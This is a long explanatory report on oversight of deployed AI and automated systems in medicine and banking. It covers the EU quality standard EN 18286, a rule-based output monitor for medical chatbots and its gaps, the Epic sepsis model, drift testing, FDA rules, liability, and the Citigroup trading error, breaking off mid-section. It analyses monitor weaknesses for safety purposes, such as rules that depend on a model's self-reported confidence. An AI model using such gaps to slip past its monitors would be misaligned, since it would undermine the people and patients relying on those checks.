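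EN 18286 is a quality-management standard for organisations that provide AI systems, chiefly high-risk ones, in the European Union. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) calls it the first published standard in support of the AI Act, and BSI's *EN 18286 provides a framework for AI quality management* (2026) links it to Article 17, which requires providers to have a quality-management system. According to Digital Policy Alert, the European standards bodies adopted it on July 12, 2026. It gained legal effect as a harmonised standard on October 14. A week later, an update to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) listed it as the Act's only harmonised standard, with the others still in development.

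In the October 2025 draft, which appears in CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), "quality" can mean compliance with the AI Act's requirements for providers. The draft has clauses on monitoring in operation, changes to AI systems, suppliers, post-market monitoring and serious incidents. It defines monitoring broadly, as repeatedly determining the status of a system, process or activity. A provider could satisfy that definition with a monthly review of complaints, without checking any individual output before it reaches a user. An annex matches the clauses to those of ISO/IEC 42001, so organisations certified to that standard should be able to reuse some of their procedures.

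A hospital can reasonably expect a provider with such a system to have a procedure for investigating a miss and correcting the cause. To find out how often the monitor misses an overdose, the hospital still needs the test results, including the number of harmful cases, where they came from and which version of the monitor the provider tested.

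## A rule-based supervisor for medical chatbots

In August 2026, Wu, Nagori and Kamaleswaran of Duke University published *Deployment protocol and base model jointly determine residual risk*, which reports tests of a supervisor for medical chatbots that works entirely by fixed rules. The supervisor, which they call a sentinel, checks each answer before the user sees it. It can send a faulty answer back to the model for correction, or withhold it and refer the user to a clinician. The researchers measured how many rule-breaking answers got through with and without that referral. Amazon's pharmacy had already tried a simpler design that could only stop an answer, not correct it or refer the user to a clinician.

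### Guardrails that stop a suggestion

When a doctor sends a prescription to Amazon Pharmacy, a technician retypes the directions in a standard form and a pharmacist checks them. Pais, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Large language models for preventing medication direction errors in online pharmacies*, describe MEDIC, a system that drafts the directions for the technician. A small language model picks out the parts of the doctor's text, such as the dose and the frequency, and a program assembles them into a sentence. MEDIC makes no suggestion if any of these conditions holds:

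- A part conflicts with the drug database, such as "apply" for a tablet.
- The model finds two values for the same part.
- There is a dose but no verb.
- There is no frequency.
- The medicine is a tablet or capsule and there is no dose.

These guardrails stopped about 20% of suggestions, a figure that Pais and colleagues rounded heavily for confidentiality. They compared MEDIC on 1,200 prescriptions with a model trained on 1.5 million examples, counting errors that a pharmacist would have had to send back. The other model made 1.51 times as many errors as MEDIC overall, but only 0.58 times as many on the prescriptions for which MEDIC made a suggestion. MEDIC made fewer errors overall only because its guardrails stopped some suggestions. The two ratios imply that about three-fifths of the other model's errors were on prescriptions where the guardrails stopped a suggestion, so the rules identified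 difficult prescriptions fairly well.

After Amazon started using MEDIC, pharmacists sent back 33% fewer prescriptions for errors in the directions. This was a before-and-after comparison, so other changes at the pharmacy may explain part of the fall. MEDIC also compares what the technician typed with the doctor's text. It flagged 95.1% of past errors in an offline test, but Pais and colleagues report that its live performance differed, partly because of unpredictable human behaviour and poor data.

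Stopping an AI system does little harm in a pharmacy, because the technician then types the directions by hand and the pharmacist still checks them. But a patient who gets no answer from a chatbot may have nobody else to ask.

### The five gates

The Duke sentinel requires the model to attach a "safety card" to every answer. The card is a short record in JSON, a text format that programs can read. Its seven fields include the type of action the answer takes, the model's confidence, any missing information and the patient identifier the model used to look up records. Five gates then check the answer, the card and the context against a set of rules.

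| Gate | What it checks | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Schema | The card is complete and readable | A field is missing |
| Authority | The answer stays within the chatbot's role | "General education" that includes a specific dose |
| Completeness | The model has enough information to act | A treatment recommendation despite a missing test result |
| Tool calls | Look-ups concern the right patient, and treatment advice rests on evidence from at least one | The chatbot opens another patient's record |
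| Consistency | Answers change sensibly when the case changes | A more specific answer to a case with less information |

If a patient asks about headaches, the chatbot might label its answer as general education but recommend 400 mg of ibuprofen. The authority gate searches the text for doses and finds one that does not fit the label. The model has to remove the dose, since it can't relabel the answer as treatment when another rule forbids treatment recommendations to patients.

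Because the rules are fixed, the same output always gets the same verdict, and a reviewer can read and test each rule separately, which is an advantage over a guardrail model. Several rules, however, rely on the model's self-reports. For example, one requires the model to refer the patient onwards when its confidence is low, so a wrong answer reported with high confidence will never trigger it. The consistency gate is limited because it needs a second, altered version of the same case, which a benchmark can supply but an ordinary conversation does not.

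### Repair and handoff

When an answer breaks a rule that the model can fix, the sentinel sends it back with instructions and checks the new version. After two failed attempts, it escalates the answer. If the model has used the wrong patient's identifier, the sentinel blocks the answer at once, because an action on the wrong patient may be impossible to undo.

Wu and colleagues scored the results under two protocols. With handoff, the user receives a fixed message such as "Please consult your healthcare provider" instead of a blocked or escalated answer, and a clinician would then take over. Without handoff, the user receives the answer that the sentinel could not fix. The researchers included the second protocol to measure how well the models repair their own mistakes, and do not propose it for real use. They simulated the handoff by substituting the message, and sent nothing to a clinician.

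They tested five models (Qwen 7B, Llama 8B, Meditron 7B, Gemma 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5) on two sets of 200 scenarios. One set was synthetic and covered eight kinds of harm equally, including missed emergencies, medication errors and demographic bias. The other came from hospital records. The results below are for the synthetic set, using the repair method the researchers recommend. The strict rate counts every withheld answer as a violation.

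| Model | Violations without the sentinel | Delivered with handoff | Answers withheld | Strict rate | Delivered without handoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B | 65.0% | 2.5% | 48.5% | 49.5% | 49.5% |
| Llama 8B | 62.5% | 1.0% | 35.0% | 35.0% | 35.0% |
| Meditron 7B | 24.0% | 3.5% | 19.0% | 20.5% | 20.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 11.0% | 0.0% | 1.5% | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| Gemma 4 | 6.5% | 1.0% | 0.5% | 1.5% | 1.0% |

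Wu and colleagues summarise the delivered-violation rate as at most 6% with handoff and 0 to 50% without it. Their detailed results with handoff are slightly better, at most 4% on either set. The range without handoff uses each model's best result with repair. When the sentinel only detected faults and did not try to repair them, Qwen 7B's rate was 82%.

A larger test used 2,935 scenarios from 645 patient encounters at three US hospital sites. Llama 70B, a bigger version of Llama 8B, broke the rules in 24.9% of its answers when unsupervised. With the sentinel and repair, the rate of delivered violations was 0.0% with handoff and 2.4% without it.

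If the 2,935 cases were independent, the observed 0.0% would mean, with 95% confidence, that the true violation rate is below about 0.1%. But each encounter supplied four or five cases, and a correlation of 0.5 between cases from the same encounter would raise that limit to roughly 0.3%. That is still a good result, though it covers only violations that the rules can detect.

### Why malformed answers resist repair

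The repair conversion rate, which is the share of repair attempts that end with an answer the sentinel allows, varied widely between models. On the synthetic set, with the basic repair method, it was 95.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.9% for Qwen 7B.

Most of this difference comes from the safety card. When the card is readable, the sentinel can find the fault and tell the model to correct it, for example by removing a dose, but a malformed card gives the repair stage no reliable information. Qwen 7B broke the format rule 88 times in 200 unsupervised answers, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemma 4 never did. More structured repair prompts, which guide the model back to the required format, raised the share of Qwen 7B's answers that reached users from 21.5% to 51.5%.

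Wu and colleagues conclude that repair conversion determines how safe a model is without handoff, and that the two rankings match. Their figures for Llama 8B contradict this. The model converted 95.5% of its repairs, the same share as Claude Sonnet 4.5, yet about 35% of its answers were still violations without handoff. This is because the sentinel attempted only 22 repairs and blocked 69 other or unrepaired answers. Using the wrong patient identifier is the only fault that leads to a block. Conversion therefore predicts safety only if the sentinel is allowed to try to repair most faults.

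The format rule also makes the violation rate hard to interpret, because a high rate may mean that a model gives dangerous advice or only that it formats the card badly. When the researchers trained Llama 8B further on medical safety examples, its unsupervised violation rate rose by 13 to 38 percentage points on three benchmarks. Its clinical reasoning was intact, but it had become worse at writing the card. Adding 400 examples of correct formatting brought the rate below its original level.

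### What the delivered rate leaves out

Handoff automatically lowers the delivered-violation rate, because whenever the sentinel withholds an answer, the user gets a fixed message that cannot recommend a drug or open the wrong record. The rate would be 0% if the sentinel withheld every answer.

On HealthBench Hard, a separate set of 1,000 medical conversations, Llama 8B delivered no violations, but only 9.8% of its answers reached users. On the hospital encounters, Llama 70B and Llama 8B both had a violation rate of 0.0% with handoff, but users received 98% of Llama 70B's answers and only about 36% of Llama 8B's.

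The strict rate corrects for this, and for the five models it is almost identical to the rate without handoff. The handoff changes what the user sees but doesn't make the model's own answers any less faulty. A hospital comparing products should therefore ask for the strict rate and the share of answers withheld, as well as the headline figure.

The share of answers withheld also determines the clinicians' workload. Wu and colleagues suggest that a service can tolerate escalating 20–30% of answers if staff are available. Qwen 7B and Llama 8B exceed that range even with the recommended repair method. If a clinic's chatbot receives 1,000 questions a day and a clinician needs five minutes for each withheld answer, clinicians would spend about 40 hours a day on withheld answers with Qwen 7B and about 25 minutes with Gemma 4.

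### One physician's review

An answer can follow all the rules and still be medically wrong. To see how often this happened, Wu and colleagues asked an emergency physician to review 50 of Llama 70B's outputs from the hospital encounters, 30 that the sentinel had allowed and 20 that it had intercepted. The physician did not know which were which.

Five of the 30 allowed outputs (16.7%, 95% confidence interval 7.3% to 33.6%) were potentially harmful, and the physician rated two of the five as catastrophic. All five contained clinical reasoning errors, including a misread laboratory result, a missed neurological emergency and an unsuitable drug. The sentinel has no rules for such errors, and a general-purpose content filter would probably miss them too, because it screens for forbidden subjects.

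This system had delivered no violations by the automated measure. If the 30 outputs were typical of the roughly 2,880 that it allowed, between about 210 and 970 of those could have been harmful. The interval is wide because the sample is small, and it does not account for possible errors in the physician's judgement. Only one physician rated the outputs, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that even trained experts often disagree in reviews of this kind.

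The physician rated none of the 20 intercepted outputs as harmful but all of them as lacking critical information. These ratings were inevitable because the physician saw the message telling the user to consult a provider, not the answer it had replaced. The review therefore can't show whether the sentinel was right to intercept those answers. A message without medical content may also do harm that a rating of its text doesn't capture. For instance, someone with the first signs of a stroke needs to be told to call an ambulance immediately.

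### The clinician as a second check

Wu and colleagues argue that the sentinel works well alongside human oversight, and cite a simulation study as evidence that clinicians reliably catch unsafe AI advice. The study, *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025), put 38 intensive-care physicians in a mock ward with a mannequin and a researcher playing the nurse. For each of six patients, the physicians chose drug doses and then saw a recommendation that supposedly came from an AI system. Two of the six recommendations were unsafe.

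The physicians stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations (92% if requests for a senior opinion count as stopping them) and 29% of the safe ones. For an output monitor, the 83% would be its recall and the 29% its false-positive rate. Physicians may do worse in practice, because the unsafe doses were extreme and there was no time pressure. Festor and colleagues also warn that their definition of "unsafe" could overstate how often physicians would step in.

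Subtler errors are harder to catch. Qazi and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of such errors in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all taken a 20-hour course on using AI. Each physician diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half the physicians, three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors. About 70% of each group chose to consult the recommendations, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

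Physicians who received only correct advice scored 84.9% on average, and those who received some wrong advice scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points, with a 95% interval of 8.3 to 19.7. The loss on the three affected cases was probably larger, since the average also includes three cases with correct advice. The trial had no group without AI, so some of the difference may come from missing out on good advice rather than being misled by bad advice.

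Two later studies come closer to separating these effects. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, had 46 physicians answer dermatology questions alone and then again after seeing an AI system's answer with its sources. Overall accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. But in 48 decisions the physician had been right and the AI was wrong, and physicians kept the right answer in only 31 of these (64.6%). They kept it in 8 of the 23 decisions where they thought at least one source supported the wrong answer, and in 23 of the 25 where they thought none did. These numbers are small, and physicians who already found the AI's answer convincing may have judged its sources more generously.

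*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) reports on 260 simulated consultations by thirteen family doctors, with access to the AI assistant's suggestions assigned at random. Where the assistant was wrong, the doctors' first diagnosis matched its mistake in 55.8% of consultations when they could see the suggestion and 38.8% when they could not. The difference was not statistically significant, and the researchers' listed affiliations include the company that makes the assistant. The 38.8% figure is also worrying, because it shows that doctors often made the same mistake as the AI on these difficult cases without seeing its suggestion. A human reviewer may therefore miss some of the model's errors.

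Wrong AI suggestions mislead experienced clinicians too, though less often than inexperienced ones. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct readings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. Explanations may not help much. *From model failure to system harm* summarises a randomised study of 457 clinicians in which biased AI lowered diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points and image-based explanations gave no significant protection.

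A clinician who receives a withheld answer from the sentinel is in a better position than the physicians in these experiments, because the handoff is a warning. There is some evidence that warnings work. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave some of their 72 physicians a note on ChatGPT's general accuracy and a traffic-light rating for each recommendation. Those physicians scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9). The ratings were an average from three other language models, so they would be least useful where all the models make the same mistake.

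Warnings lose their value if too many are wrong or trivial. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* found that clinicians at a group of clinics in Kenya ignored many useful recommendations from an AI tool and reported losing confidence in it after it gave poor ones. Someone who has to deal with 485 withheld answers a day, many stopped by a badly written safety card, could easily start approving them without much thought. A hospital could reduce the risk of anchoring on the model's draft by showing the clinician only the patient's question, but the clinician would then have to write every answer from scratch.

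The sentinel allowed the five harmful outputs in the Duke review, so even a perfect clinician checking the cases it handed over would not have caught them. If the user was a patient, nobody with medical training would have seen them. If the user was a doctor, they would have been in much the same position as the physicians in the 2025 trial, who read plausible but wrong advice with no warning attached.

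## Hospital alerts: the Epic sepsis model and US device rules

A physician can judge a chatbot's answer by reading it, but nobody can judge a single risk score that way, because a 10% chance of sepsis is compatible with the patient developing it or not. To find out how well a model works, a hospital has to compare thousands of scores with what happened to the patients. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted a sepsis model from Epic Systems, a large supplier of electronic health records, and the model's poor performance became widely known only when outsiders made this comparison.

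Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. Epic released the first version of its sepsis model in 2018. Every 15 minutes, a regression formula turns data from the patient's record into a score between 0 and 100, and staff receive an alert when the score reaches a threshold the hospital has chosen.

### The Michigan test

In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021), researchers at the University of Michigan tested the model on 38,455 hospitalisations of 27,697 adults between December 2018 and October 2019. They compared its scores with a definition of sepsis based partly on federal surveillance criteria. With the threshold at 6, the results were as follows.

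| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model raised an alert in 18% of hospitalisations but missed 67% of sepsis cases (a recall of 33%). Its false-positive rate was 17% and its precision was 12%.

The model's area under the curve (AUC) was 0.63. The AUC is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with sepsis than to one without it. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect model would score 1. Epic had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83.

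In University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explained why his team's results differed from Epic's. Epic had identified sepsis cases from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and had dated the start of sepsis from the clinician's first action, such as ordering antibiotics. A model can do well on that test by flagging patients whose doctors already suspect sepsis. The Michigan team excluded alerts that came after a clinician had intervened. Singh criticised Epic's definition as less relevant to patients, but did not accuse the company of miscalculating.

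A later Michigan study of the same version found that its accuracy depended greatly on timing. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Accuracy of Epic's sepsis model faces scrutiny*, the model correctly identified high-risk patients 87% of the time over the whole hospital stay. The figure fell to 62% when researchers used only data from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 53% when they used only data from before the first order for a blood culture. Jenna Wiens, a co-author, suspected that some of the data reflected clinicians' own suspicions.

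### Epic's reply and the second version

Epic objected that the researchers had used a hypothetical set-up without the tuning a hospital would do first. In Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, the company described the threshold as low, suitable for a rapid-response team that "wants to cast a wide net", and said doctors and nurses on a ward would use a higher one. But the threshold of 6 was within Epic's recommended range, and a higher one would have missed at least as many cases. The AUC would not have changed, because it covers every possible threshold.

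Epic also argued that the model is meant to find patients whom clinicians might overlook. This is a fair point, since an alert is most useful when nobody has noticed the problem. The model identified 183 patients with sepsis who did not receive antibiotics in time, but staff would have had to assess about 38 patients with alerts to find each one.

*Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that Epic said it began work on a second version in February 2021, four months before the paper appeared. The second version, released in 2022, combines many small decision trees, and each hospital can train it on its own patients' data. Epic also adopted Sepsis-3, an international definition that requires both a suspected infection and organ damage.

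The new version is clearly better. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) followed 227,091 hospital encounters at four US health systems after each had switched to the new version. To compare the sites, they chose the threshold that gave 60% recall at each one.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
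| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold for 60% recall | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| False-positive rate | 17% | 12% | 6% | 4% |
| Precision | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases excluded | 30.1% | 15.4% | 9.8% | 20.0% |

The old version, running silently on the same patients, had AUCs of 0.65 to 0.84 and a precision of 7% to 14%. The threshold that achieved 60% recall was more than twice as high at Emory as at Michigan, so a hospital that copied another's setting could miss far more cases than it expected. Wong and colleagues suggest that sepsis is harder to predict in specialist hospitals, where patients have more complex illnesses and more of them develop sepsis after admission.

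The last row also matters because, on Epic's advice, the researchers discarded scores from the first hour if the patient had no blood count yet, and excluded patients who met the sepsis criteria during that time. If those patients count as misses, recall at Michigan falls from 60% to about 42%. Many of them may have been so obviously ill that no alert was necessary, but a hospital can't assume that the model is monitoring them.

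Alerts remain a burden because staff would have to deal with between 21 and 35 of them to catch one case that would begin within 12 hours. Suppressing repeat alerts for eight hours reduces the total, but most of the remaining alerts are still false. The AUCs in the table are for whole hospital stays. When Wong and colleagues judged each prediction on whether sepsis began within four hours, the AUCs fell to between 0.75 and 0.86. According to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, many researchers validate such models at the patient level. A nurse sees individual predictions, so a vendor's figure for whole stays may make the alerts sound more useful than they are.

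By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version, according to Epic. More than 100 organisations still used the first.

### When treatment changes the outcome

Suppose the model raises an alert for 100 patients, 50 of whom would develop sepsis without extra treatment. Doctors respond to the alerts and prevent 20 of these cases. The hospital then counts 30 cases and calculates a precision of 30%, down from 50% before, although the model's predictions are no worse.

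Recall falls as well. If another 50 patients develop sepsis without an alert, the model identified 50 of the 100 patients who were going to develop it. The hospital sees only 80 cases, 30 of them with an alert, and calculates a recall of 37.5% instead of 50%. The model therefore appears worse as treatment becomes more effective. A hospital that relied on these figures might abandon a useful model. It might also retrain the model on the new outcomes, which would make it underestimate the risk for patients like those whom treatment had saved.

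Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, propose a correction. If doctors act only on alerts, and the model affects patients only through treatment, then

true precision = observed precision − (effect of the model ÷ share of patients with an alert)

where the effect is the change in the share of all patients who develop sepsis. Suppose there were 1,000 patients in the example. The alerts prevented 20 cases, an effect of −2%, and 10% of patients had an alert. The true precision is 30% + 20%, or 50%.

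Nobody can observe the 20 cases that didn't happen, so Ansari and colleagues estimate them from how many more patients receive treatment after the model is introduced and how well the treatment works. If doctors treat 40 more patients and treatment prevents sepsis in half of them, the estimate is 20. In simulations, the method's estimates were close to the true figures even when the observed precision was about 65% too low.

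The correction depends on a good estimate of the treatment's effect, which is hard to get from hospital records because doctors tend to treat the sickest patients. An unrecorded difference between treated and untreated patients could bias the result, and no test can rule that out. The correction also handles only one prediction per patient or encounter. Epic's model makes one every 15 minutes, so a hospital could not apply the correction to it without further work.

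A hospital could avoid the problem by withholding alerts from some patients at random and measuring the model's accuracy on them. This is reliable, but it hides warnings from patients who may be developing sepsis. That is easier to defend before a hospital adopts a model than after its staff have come to rely on it. The hospital could instead track deaths and other outcomes across all its patients, but these may improve for unrelated reasons, or stay the same because staff ignore good alerts.

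Alerts can also make a model look better than it is. Under Sepsis-3, as Wong and colleagues applied it, a patient counts as having a suspected infection only after a clinician orders a culture and at least two doses of antibiotics. An alert may prompt those orders, and if the patient already has organ damage from another cause, the false alarm is counted as a correct prediction. Patients with sepsis whom nobody tested or treated are not counted as cases, so the model's failures to flag them are not counted either. Sepsis rates at the four sites did not change noticeably after the switch, which is somewhat reassuring. But all four had already used the old version's alerts, so the comparison cannot show what the rates would be without alerts.

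### Testing for drift

A model's performance may also change after release because of drift. In *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025) argue that hospitals should look for drift with formal statistical tests, which have known error rates, instead of occasional manual checks. The requirements for a test depend on what the hospital wants to detect.

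| What changes | Example | Are outcomes needed? |
|---|---|---|
| The patients (covariate shift) | A new clinic brings in younger patients | No |
| How common the illness is (label shift) | Flu season begins | Usually |
| The link between the data and the illness (concept drift) | A new guideline changes how doctors diagnose it | Yes |
| The model's performance | Recall falls below an agreed minimum | Yes |

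The first test is easy to run because the hospital already has the patients' data. But a change in the patients may not reduce the model's performance, and performance can fall without such a change. Dolin and colleagues therefore treat a detected shift as a reason to test performance, which requires the hospital to know which patients really had sepsis.

The number of cases it needs can be large. Suppose a hospital expects a recall of *p*₀ and wants to notice if it falls to *p*₁. With a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of noticing the fall, it needs roughly

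n = [(1.645√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842√(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₀ − p₁)]²

sepsis cases. Noticing a fall from 60% to 50% takes about 150 cases, and a fall to 55% takes about 600. MetroHealth, the hospital with the highest AUC in the four-site test, recorded 1,850 cases in just over a year. It could notice the larger fall in about a month and the smaller one in about four. But only 164 of its cases were in Hispanic patients, so noticing even the larger fall in that group would take nearly a year.

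More frequent tests would not solve this. A hospital that ran a separate test every month, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, would have a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. It could use methods designed for repeated testing, but these need stronger evidence at each test. If treatment has altered the outcomes, a test may also detect only the treatment's success. Dolin and colleagues leave that causal problem to future work.

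The AUC can also miss drift that directly affects alerts. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025) describes models for acute kidney injury that continued to rank patients well over nine years while their predicted probabilities became less accurate. If every patient's score rises by the same amount, the ranking and the AUC stay the same, but more patients cross the alert threshold. A hospital should therefore track the number of alerts and compare predicted with actual risk.

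When an outcome takes a long time to appear, an earlier one can stand in for it. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* gives the example of checking a model that predicts 30-day survival against survival at five days. *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI* (Fang, Cheuy and colleagues, 2026) recommends a method for AI in radiology that warns the user in real time when confidence in a result is low. The warning may prevent harm to that patient, but the method will not catch errors in results it rates as reliable.

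Dolin and colleagues cite a review that found that only 9% of the AI health tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had a plan for surveillance after release. Fang and colleagues want policymakers to consider requiring vendors to monitor their products. Paragon Health Institute proposes retesting products periodically, and less often if they prove stable, without requiring hospitals to share patient data or manufacturers to share their code. A model like Epic's would still need local testing because its performance varies so much between hospitals.

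### When software counts as a device

The FDA can regulate software only if it is a medical device under federal law. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excludes decision-support software that meets all four of these criteria:

- It does not process medical images, signals from diagnostic tests, or patterns such as a continuous heart trace.
- It displays, analyses or prints medical information.
- It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional.
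- It lets the professional review the basis for a recommendation independently, so that they need not rely primarily on the software.

The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), final guidance issued on January 29 to replace a version from earlier that month, explains how the agency interprets these criteria. In the FDA's view, software for a critical, time-sensitive decision does not meet the fourth criterion, because the clinician is unlikely to have time to review the reasoning. For example, the FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules against a program that predicts a patient's future risk of heart problems from ordinary clinical data, but the same program would be a regulated device if it predicted the risk over the next 24 hours.

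A sepsis alert often gives only hours of warning, so on this reading it is probably a device. But the guidance is not binding, and the Act has no separate rule about urgent decisions. A manufacturer could argue that its alert displays enough information for a nurse to check it quickly, though a court might not agree.

The 2026 guidance is more lenient towards software that gives a single recommendation. The FDA still considers that such software fails the third criterion, but it will not enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. Because this is an enforcement decision, the agency could reverse it without a change in the law. The FDA made the original January changes without seeking public comment, as National Law Review points out.

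The exclusion does not cover software that makes recommendations to patients, so a chatbot like those in the Duke tests could not qualify when advising a patient on treatment, even if a sentinel checked its answers.

### Binding duties and recommendations

Much of what the FDA publishes about AI is advice. The table separates it from the duties that manufacturers of devices must meet.

| Subject | Binding | Recommended |
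|---|---|---|
| Whether software is a device | The four criteria in the Act | The FDA's interpretation (final, January 2026) |
| Harm after release | Reports of deaths and serious injuries that the device may have caused or contributed to | None in the AI guidance |
| Changes to the device | A new submission where the law requires one, unless an authorised plan covers the change | What a change plan for an AI device should contain (final, August 2025) |
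| Performance over time | General quality-management rules | AI-specific advice on monitoring (draft, January 2025) |

The duty to report harm works badly when a model misses a case. Staff can see that an infusion pump has failed when it delivers too much of a drug, but when a sepsis model gives a low score to a patient who then dies, they may see only a patient who deteriorated quickly. Nobody is likely to report the model unless someone checks the scores afterwards. If the software is not a device, the device rules do not require the manufacturer to report harm. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Health Care—but Not Without Human Oversight* warns that no central reporting is required when a patient receives inappropriate care because of faulty AI.

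An optional predetermined change control plan lets a manufacturer obtain permission for changes in advance. Congress authorised these plans in 2022, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026). The manufacturer describes what it will change and how it will assess each change. It can then make those changes without a new submission, provided the device remains safe and effective. For a sepsis model, the plan might allow retraining on each hospital's records if the new version reaches a recall of 60% on recent patients there.

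Such a plan covers changes that the manufacturer makes, so it might not reveal that an unchanged model has become less accurate because the patients have changed. The FDA addresses monitoring in *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), its draft guidance on the whole life of an AI device. It was still a draft in April 2026, when MedTech Dive (2026) reported that the agency was reviewing comments and planned a final version. The FDA had put the final version on the lower-priority B-list of *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026*. Even a final version would contain recommendations and would not by itself oblige a manufacturer to monitor recall.

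Congress has asked the FDA to report whether it needs new powers to oversee AI devices after release. According to the Congressional Research Service, some people think the existing powers are flexible enough. That view is reasonable for changes to devices, where the law already allows for advance plans. The case for new powers is stronger for monitoring, because a manufacturer that does not look for cases its device missed may have nothing to report.

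### Who answers for a missed case

A patient whose sepsis went undetected could sue the clinician, the hospital or the manufacturer, mostly under state law. The clinician owes the patient reasonable care whether or not an alert appears. If a patient is confused and has a high fever and falling blood pressure, the lack of an alert does little to justify waiting. Ignoring an alert is not automatically negligent, since most alerts are false. A court would consider what a competent clinician would have done with all the information available.

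A hospital is generally liable for the negligence of its employees, and may also be negligent itself. In *Darling v. Charleston Community Memorial Hospital* (1965), the Illinois Supreme Court upheld a verdict against a hospital after a patient with a broken leg developed gangrene and lost part of the leg. The jury could find that the hospital had too few trained nurses to recognise the problem, or that it should have required a specialist's opinion. Similarly, a patient could argue that a hospital was negligent if it chose an alert threshold without testing it, or assigned nobody to answer the alerts. Wong and colleagues advise hospitals to validate the model locally, so a hospital that never did so would have to explain why.

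A manufacturer's exposure to lawsuits depends partly on how its product reached the market. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that federal law blocks many state-law claims about devices that have been through premarket approval, the FDA's most demanding review. Most AI devices have come through the 510(k) route, in which the manufacturer shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the Court let claims proceed over a pacemaker part cleared this way. Software that is not a device does not have this federal protection, but a patient may have to show that it is a "product" before using the stricter rules of product liability. US courts have not settled whether software in general is a product.

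Those three decisions involved a broken leg, a catheter and a pacemaker, so they give only limited guidance on a predictive model. Causation may be the hardest part of such a case, because the patient has to show that an alert would probably have led to earlier treatment and a better outcome. In the 2021 study, 660 of the 843 patients whom the model identified received antibiotics in time by the researchers' measure, so an alert might have made little difference to them. A patient's best evidence would be records showing that the score rose hours before anyone acted, so it is important that the hospital keeps the scores that did not trigger an alert.

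## Bank controls: the Citigroup trading error and the 2026 model-risk guidance

A doctor or nurse can ignore a sepsis alert. Banks can also program their systems to refuse an order, with no option for the trader to override the refusal. Citigroup's London trading firm had both dismissible warnings and automatic blocks on May 2, 2022, when a typing error got past them. Two British regulators, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), fined the firm in May 2024 and published detailed accounts of what went wrong. The FCA regulates conduct in financial markets, and the PRA, part of the Bank of England, supervises the safety of large banks.

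The case did not involve AI. A trader typed the order, and a conventional algorithm sold the shares, splitting large orders into small ones according to each stock's usual trading volume. But the controls did the same job as an output monitor, and the regulators recorded what each one did, with some actions timed to the second.

### How $58 million became $444 billion

The trader wanted to sell a basket of European shares worth $58 million to hedge part of a client's trade. According to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024), the trader typed 58 million into the field for index units instead of the one for dollar value. One unit was worth about $7,684, so the system created orders to sell 349 stocks worth $444 billion.

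The trader checked the size in a field that normally multiplies the units by the index price. The price feed was down, so the system used −1 as the price and the field showed −58,000,000, the figure the trader expected. Other fields on the same screen showed the true value.

The system then compared the orders with its limits. A hard block cancels an order, and the trader cannot override it. A soft block displays a warning that the trader can dismiss.

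| Limit | Type | Threshold | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of one order | Hard | $2 billion | Cancelled the orders above it |
| Shares in one order | Hard | 200 million | Cancelled the orders above it |
| Value of one order | Soft | $50 million | Trader overrode it |
| Order size compared with the stock's average daily volume | Soft | 30% | Trader overrode it |
| Value of the whole basket | Soft | $100 million | Trader overrode it |
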